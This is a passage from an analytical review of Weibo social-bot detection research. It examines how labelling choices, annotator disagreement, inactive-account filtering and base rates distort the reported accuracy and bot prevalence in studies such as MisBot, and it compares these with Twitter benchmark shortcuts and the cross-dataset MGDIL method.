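| Description and picture | Both on the profile | Yes, but easy to fake |
| Verification badge | Badge with a colour for individuals or organisations | Partly |
| Traits of the name | One public name, sometimes "user" and a number | Partly |
| Likes the account has given | Missing from MisBot's fields and the crawler's sample record | Uncertain |

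The most valuable addition to MisBot's attributes would be the date each account was opened, which can be used to calculate daily averages. An account with 3,842 posts, like the one shown in the MisBot study, averages 26 posts a day if it is five months old and about one if it is ten years old.

The badge is riskier because most ordinary people on Weibo don't have one, but CommentRobert does. A classifier that relied on it would miss this bot and could flag many of the people it replies to.

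Weibo also gives each account a user level, a feature the Twitter data lacked. This level, which DABot used, rises slowly and measures more than the account's age, but outsiders may no longer be able to collect it.

Registration dates may be more useful for detecting groups of bots than single bots. For example, most accounts in one of Zhang and Lu's groups of fake followers had registered at about the same time. A language model can give each account in such a group its own writing style, but it can't change when the accounts were registered. An operator who buys old accounts from many owners would avoid this pattern.

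Researchers could run a first test on Weibo with Wan and colleagues' labelled accounts by collecting opening dates for those that still exist, adding the daily averages and retraining the same classifiers. To test LLM-driven bots, they would need new labels and more than a random split of the data. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends training on older data and testing on newer data, which would show whether a history classifier still works after operators have had time to buy or age their accounts.

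## How labels and sampling shape the scores

Adding account creation dates to Wan and colleagues' data might improve the feature-based classifiers, but the scores would still measure agreement with the labels that people gave those accounts. Nobody outside Weibo can check whether an account is automated, so each research group has used a substitute, such as paid annotators' opinions, accounts bought from a follower shop, or Weibo's own announcements. The choice of substitute affects which bots end up in the test and which kind of classifier looks best.

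### Who or what decided

| Study | Source of the labels | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| MisBot | Majority of three paid annotators, judging mainly by posts | Annotators often disagree, and devoted fans can count as bots |
| DABot | Researchers with six criteria, then a decision tree for 92% of the labels | The tree used the same features as the classifier |
| Marionette study (2015) | Purchases from Taobao shops | Only bots that shops sell |
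| Li and Zhang | Weibo's list of AI accounts | Undisclosed bots count as human |
| CatchSync | At least three of five students, looking at account pages | A convincing zombie counts as normal |
| Zhang and Lu | Overlapping follower lists, with a hand check of 100 accounts | People who all followed the same accounts at sign-up can count as fake |

Labels based on purchases or on Weibo's own announcements don't depend on how an account looks, so they give neither text nor account features an obvious advantage. The bias comes from which bots get into the sample. Shops sell followers, so a detector tested on purchased accounts could miss an AI commentator entirely. Weibo's list contains bots whose operators weren't hiding them.

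When people label accounts by inspecting them, a classifier benefits from using the same evidence they used, such as the posts in MisBot or the six criteria in DABot. Its score then partly measures how well it imitates the labellers.

### What MisBot's annotators looked for

Wan and colleagues decided not to define a social bot, because they considered the judgment subjective. Their guideline instead gave annotators seven signs with examples:

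- Advertising makes up more than 40% of the posts.
- More than 80% of the posts are about one star.
- The account reposts a lot, on no particular subject and without adding anything original.
- It posts a lot of unverified, negative claims.
- Its posts carry an "automatically" flag, or the account calls itself a bot.
- It publishes the same post again and again.
- It posts illegal content, such as gore or pornography.

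An annotator can check nearly all of these criteria by reading posts. None of them concerns the number of followers or accounts followed, the verification badge or paid membership, which are among the attributes that MisBot's feature-based classifiers used. An account with 12 followers that follows 2,000 strangers isn't a bot under this guideline unless its posts look suspicious.

The fourth and seventh signs describe objectionable posts, which a person can easily write by hand. The fifth, "automated behavior", may also match human users. One example is an account with several posts that say only "Quick repost", which is probably the default text when someone reposts with a single tap.

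The researchers recruited 315 annotators and gave each 1,000 accounts to label, plus 20 easy ones as a test. An annotator who got more than 80% of the easy accounts right earned 200 yuan (about $28), or roughly 0.2 yuan per account. The researchers told annotators to trust their first impression when unsure. The 300 people who passed had an average accuracy of 93.75% on the easy accounts, and each account in the sample received labels from three of them.

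Their agreement on the ordinary accounts was much lower. Wan and colleagues report an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. This measure compares P, the share of pairs of annotators who agree, with Pₑ, the share who would agree by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose 37% of votes were for "bot", the same as the share of active accounts that ended up with that label. Chance agreement is then 0.37² + 0.63², or 0.53, and a kappa of 0.43 means two annotators agreed about 73% of the time.

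With three annotators and two possible answers, every vote is either unanimous or two to one. A unanimous vote contains three agreeing pairs and a split vote only one, so if u is the share of unanimous votes,

u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.73

and u is about 0.6. On roughly 40% of the accounts, then, one annotator out of three disagreed with the label that the account received. If only 20% of the votes were for "bot", the figure would be 27%.

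This also puts the classifiers' accuracy in a different light. If the annotators were interchangeable, a fourth would agree with the majority of the other three on only about 73% to 80% of the accounts. The average of the four best classifiers agreed with it on 85%. Some of its remaining "errors" are probably accounts that another three people would have labelled differently. (The kappa may cover inactive accounts too, which are harder to judge, so agreement on the accounts used for testing could have been higher.)

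Labelling errors of this kind make all the classifiers look worse, but not necessarily by the same amount. If an annotator overlooks a zombie account because its six posts are harmless, a text-based classifier that uses the same posts will probably make the same mistake and be scored as correct, while a feature-based classifier that correctly flags the account for its strange follower counts will be scored as wrong.

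### Half the accounts had too little to read

Wan and colleagues dropped 51,464 of the 100,000 randomly chosen accounts that people had labelled, classing them as inactive. This was reasonable because the annotators reported that they couldn't judge accounts with so little text, and because silent accounts hardly take part in the spread of news, which the researchers were studying.

The filter still removed many of the bots that only account features could have caught, such as basic zombie followers. The seven-point lead of posts over account attributes therefore applies only to the half of Weibo accounts that post.

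The attributes would not necessarily have performed better on the other half, because a feature-based classifier would have had to separate zombie accounts from people who had signed up and lost interest, whose counts can be similar. MisBot's labels can't be used to test this, because the annotators considered them unreliable.

The same filter affects the share of bots that the study reports. Of the 952,955 accounts involved in spreading the news items, only 411,635 were active enough for the automatic annotator to label. It flagged 65,749 of these as bots, or 16%. The other 541,320 accounts have no label. If the annotator's labels are correct, the share of bots among all the accounts could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the unlabeled accounts were bots, to 64%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the 16% figure covers fewer than half of the accounts involved.

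### Fans who automate their own accounts

The guideline's rule about celebrities is harder to defend than its rule about advertising, because many real fans post almost entirely about celebrities, and some of them use software to post.

The best-documented case is Xingyuan (roughly "star aid"), an app that let fans repost Weibo posts in bulk by getting around Weibo's limit on how often one account can repost a post. A fan started designing it around 2015, according to Global Times' *Illegal support* (2021). Users of similar apps told the newspaper that a fan pays, links the app to a star and to the fan's own accounts, and sorts the accounts into groups.

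Fans call the practice *lunbo* (taking turns to repost). One 20-year-old fan described a "hot" version, in which a fan posts from their main account and reposts from a side account, and a "cold" version, in which only side accounts post and repost.

Beijing police said that the app's operator had once shared a post by the singer Cai Xukun 100 million times, as Zhang (2019) reported in *Beijing Police Arrest Suspect in Pop Stars Popularity Scam*. Cai had 25 million followers at the time, according to Campaign Asia's *China shuts down app blamed for generating 100 million reposts*, so the post was shared four times for every follower.

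Police arrested the developer in June 2019. On 31 December 2020, the People's Court of Fengtai District in Beijing convicted him of providing programs for intruding into computer systems. It sentenced him to five years in prison and fined him 100,000 yuan, according to The Star's *Fake traffic app developer sentenced to five years in prison* (2021). According to the court document, the app's membership fees came to 6.3 million yuan, less than the 8 million police had alleged. Global Times called the case the first criminal trial over this practice in mainland China.

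The conviction was for the software, so it doesn't settle whether the accounts were bots. Under a definition based on automation, a side account that reposts through an app is a bot even though a real fan owns it. A fan who types every post by hand is not. MisBot's rule about stars draws the line elsewhere:

| Account | Automated? | Bot under the 80% rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Fan who types every post, 90% of them about one star | No | Yes |
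| Fan's side account that only reposts the star through an app | Yes | Yes |
| Fan's main account, 60% about the star, partly through an app | Partly | No, though another sign may apply |
| Bought follower of the star with no posts | Yes | Too inactive for the study |

The rule wrongly labels the first account a bot, and a text-based classifier can learn this mistake because a star's name in all five posts is easy to detect. The test then counts flagging this fan as a correct detection. Follower counts and badges are weak evidence of what someone posts, so a feature-based classifier would often fail to flag the same fan, and the test would count this as a missed bot. Wan and colleagues don't report how many accounts received their label because of each sign, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it could be considerable on a site with as much fan activity as Weibo.

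The right definition of a bot depends on the purpose, and a single label can't serve both a count of a star's real supporters and a count of organised reposts. To count supporters, a researcher needs to remove the side accounts and keep the devoted fans. To count organised reposts, it may not matter whether an app or a person made them.

### From flagged accounts to actual bots

Bots made up 38% of the accounts in MisBot's test set and posted half of the comments in Li and Zhang's. A classifier's precision will be lower where bots are rarer. Calculating how much lower requires its recall R and its false-alarm rate F, the share of humans it wrongly flags.

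For the average of MisBot's four best classifiers at the usual threshold of 0.5, R is 76.1% and F is 9.4% (283 of 2,999 humans). If a share π of the accounts are bots, the share that it flags is

f = π × R + (1 − π) × F

and therefore

π = (f − F) / (R − F)

The automatic annotator flagged 16.0% of the active accounts that had spread news. If its error rates were the same as in the test, about 10% of these accounts were bots, from (0.160 − 0.094) / (0.761 − 0.094). It would have correctly flagged 76% of those bots, or 7.5% of all the accounts. That is less than half of the 16% it flagged, so a flagged account would be slightly more likely to belong to a person than to be a bot.

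The result depends heavily on the threshold. An appendix to the MisBot study gives it as 0.75, which cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.8% and recall to 52.8%. The main text describes averaging the classifiers' scores but doesn't mention this threshold, so the table shows both cases.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 65,749 | 65,749 |
| Implied share of bots | 10% | 29% |
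| Implied precision | 47% | 96% |
| Humans among the flagged accounts | 35,000 | 2,300 |
| Bots missed | 10,000 | 57,000 |
| Expected agreement in the check of 100 accounts | 72 | 90 |

For the check in the last row, the researchers had a human expert label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged accounts from the news data. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was 0.74. Because the annotator had flagged exactly half of the accounts, chance agreement was 50%, so the expert and the annotator must have agreed on 87% of them (0.5 + 0.74 × 0.5).

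Agreement on 87 of 100 accounts fits the higher threshold well and the lower one badly, so most of the flagged accounts are probably bots by the guideline's standard. The check is small, though, and the published kappa doesn't show how many of the 13 disagreements involved flagged accounts. Precision was 74% if all of them did and 100% if none did.

If the threshold was 0.75, missed bots were the more serious error. The annotator missed almost as many bots as it found, and the true share among active accounts was closer to 29% than to the published 16%. The threshold also affects one of the study's comparisons. The annotator flagged 13.7% of the active accounts that had spread misinformation and 16.7% of those that had spread real news. After correction, the shares are 25% and 31% with the higher threshold, and 6% and 11% with the lower one. The real-news group has the higher share in each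 case, but the ratio between the two groups changes a lot.

All of this assumes that the error rates for randomly chosen accounts also hold for people who share news, which they may not. If more of the bots in the news data were repost amplifiers, whose texts come from other people, recall would probably be lower and the true share of bots even higher. If news readers repost more than the average user, the false-alarm rate could also be higher. Labelling a few hundred randomly drawn news accounts by hand would have been a much more direct check.

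Li and Zhang's classifier for AI comments had a precision of 91% on a test set with equal numbers of AI and human comments. In their full collection, only 46,021 of 463,382 comments came from disclosed bots. With a recall of 92.5% and a false-alarm rate of 9.0%, the classifier would behave roughly like this on the whole collection:

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comments | 42,600 | 3,400 | 46,000 |
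| Human comments | 37,700 | 379,700 | 417,400 |

The stylometric classifier's precision drops to about 53%. RoBERTa, which had the higher F1 on the balanced set, would have a precision of about 50%. To get back to 90% precision without losing recall, the stylometric classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%, an eighth of its current rate.

The researchers found their posts by searching for the names of bots, so AI comments probably make up less than a tenth of comments on Weibo as a whole. If the share were 1%, the classifier's precision would be around 9%. It could still help to choose comments for a closer look, but its flags alone would be a poor way to count bots.

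### Twitter classifiers that learned the dataset

Twitter research has run into a related problem. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed eleven public datasets on which earlier detectors had done very well. On most of them, decision trees limited to at most four successive tests came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy, which usually belonged to a far more complex model.

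On cresci-2017, a widely used dataset, a decision tree that checked only whether an account had ever used the word "earthquake" was about 98% accurate. The word identified the human accounts because the researchers had recruited them through an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who tweeted it.

On TwiBot-20, the best single question for telling bots from humans was whether the account had a verification badge. It gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best model. The dataset's creators started from well-known verified users and collected accounts connected to them. They automatically labelled verified accounts as human and dropped other accounts on which annotators disagreed too much. On a third dataset, caverlee-2011, much of the classification could be done using the date an account was opened, because nearly all the spam bots were opened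 no earlier than a month before data collection began.

If a simple rule does well because bots really are simple, it should also work on other datasets. Hays and colleagues tested this with a random forest that used only basic account counts. They left out each of ten datasets in turn, trained on the other nine and tested on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. It was between 0.52 and 0.62 on seven of the datasets. The three exceptions shared accounts with the training data or were collected by similar methods.

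In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) tested a Twitter classifier on types of bot missing from its training data and found that it generalized poorly. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that researchers who relied on Botometer (formerly BotOrNot) had studied misclassified people instead of bots. It recommends ignoring any claim about the prevalence of bots that comes without a list of accounts.

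That verdict is too sweeping for Weibo, where researchers have bought thousands of bots and Weibo has named others. Asking for account lists makes sense there too, because anyone could then check whether an account labelled a bot belongs to a devoted fan.

Hays and colleagues argue that collecting more data in the same way is unlikely to help, a point Rodič (2025) discusses in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, a review of 49 publications. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent approach, MGDIL, which trains a classifier to ignore the differences between datasets.

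MGDIL first turns each account into text in a standard format. It writes out the profile fields, marking missing ones as unavailable, and uses a large language model to summarize the posts by theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose. A smaller language model converts this text into a vector. One network uses the vector to classify the account as bot or human, and another uses it to predict which dataset the account came from. Training rewards the system when the first network succeeds and the second fails, so that the vector retains information that separates bots from humans without revealing the dataset. A further step moves the vectors of bots from different datasets closer together, and does the same for humans.

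The researchers trained it on 13 older Twitter datasets and tested it on TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23, which contains bots that use language models. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 for bots and the F1 for humans. Random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced test set.

| Classifier | Input | TwiBot-20 | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Account features | 60.4 | 23.4 |
| AdaBoost | Account features | 68.5 | 26.7 |
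| RoBERTa | Posts | 48.9 | 79.9 |
| MGDIL | Account features | 76.8 | 87.3 |
| MGDIL | Account features and summaries of posts | 76.7 | 94.1 |

The older feature-based classifiers transferred moderately well to TwiBot-20 but were usually wrong on Fox8-23, while the text-based RoBERTa did the opposite. Neither account attributes nor text is reliably better for detecting unfamiliar bots, so MisBot's ranking of text above attributes could reverse on another Weibo dataset.

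MGDIL is clearly better than the older methods, but its 79.8% accuracy on TwiBot-20 was slightly below the 82% that Hays and colleagues got from the verification badge alone. Their one-question decision tree had the advantage of being trained on TwiBot-20. A classifier that doesn't rely on a dataset's quirks may score lower on that dataset's test and still be more useful elsewhere.

### How the Weibo datasets compare

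The Weibo dataset DABot does poorly on the one-question test. A cut-off on a single feature, account level, would correctly classify about 85% of its hand-labelled accounts, probably because the human accounts were active users recommended by Weibo. The classifier in *Speaking like Humans, Spreading like Machines* relied most on verification, so its data may allow the same shortcut as TwiBot-20.

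MisBot does better. Its best attribute classifier was only modestly more accurate than labelling every account human, so the attributes contain no obvious giveaway. Its bots and humans also came from the same random sample, which prevents mistakes like the one with "earthquake". The text could still contain a shortcut, such as the names of celebrities or typical advertising phrases. A classifier that only counted such words would be a useful comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

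Few of the Weibo results come from data that differ from the training data in source or date:

| Study | Test on different data? |
|---|---|
| MisBot | Partly: trained on random accounts, then checked on 100 accounts from the news data |
| DABot | No: two datasets from the same collection, each with its own test accounts |
| Eleven news events | No published test on an event left out of training |
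| A-GCNII | No: one topic and one month |
| Li and Zhang | No: results for each month of 2024, but training data from the whole year |
| CatchSync | Yes: Twitter and Tencent Weibo, though it needs no training |

MisBot's check is the most useful of these for Weibo, despite its size, because it covered the accounts the researchers wanted to study. CatchSync requires no training, so it can't overfit to how a dataset was collected. Its weak accuracy on Tencent Weibo may therefore be a better guide to practical use than DABot's 98.9%.

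Some tests across datasets would need no new labels. MisBot and microblogPCU, an older public dataset of Weibo spammers, both cover followers and accounts followed, so a researcher could train a simple classifier on one and test it on the other. Testing on a later period is harder. Li and Zhang's newest labelled comments are from December 2024, and a bot operator in December 2026 can use language models two years newer.
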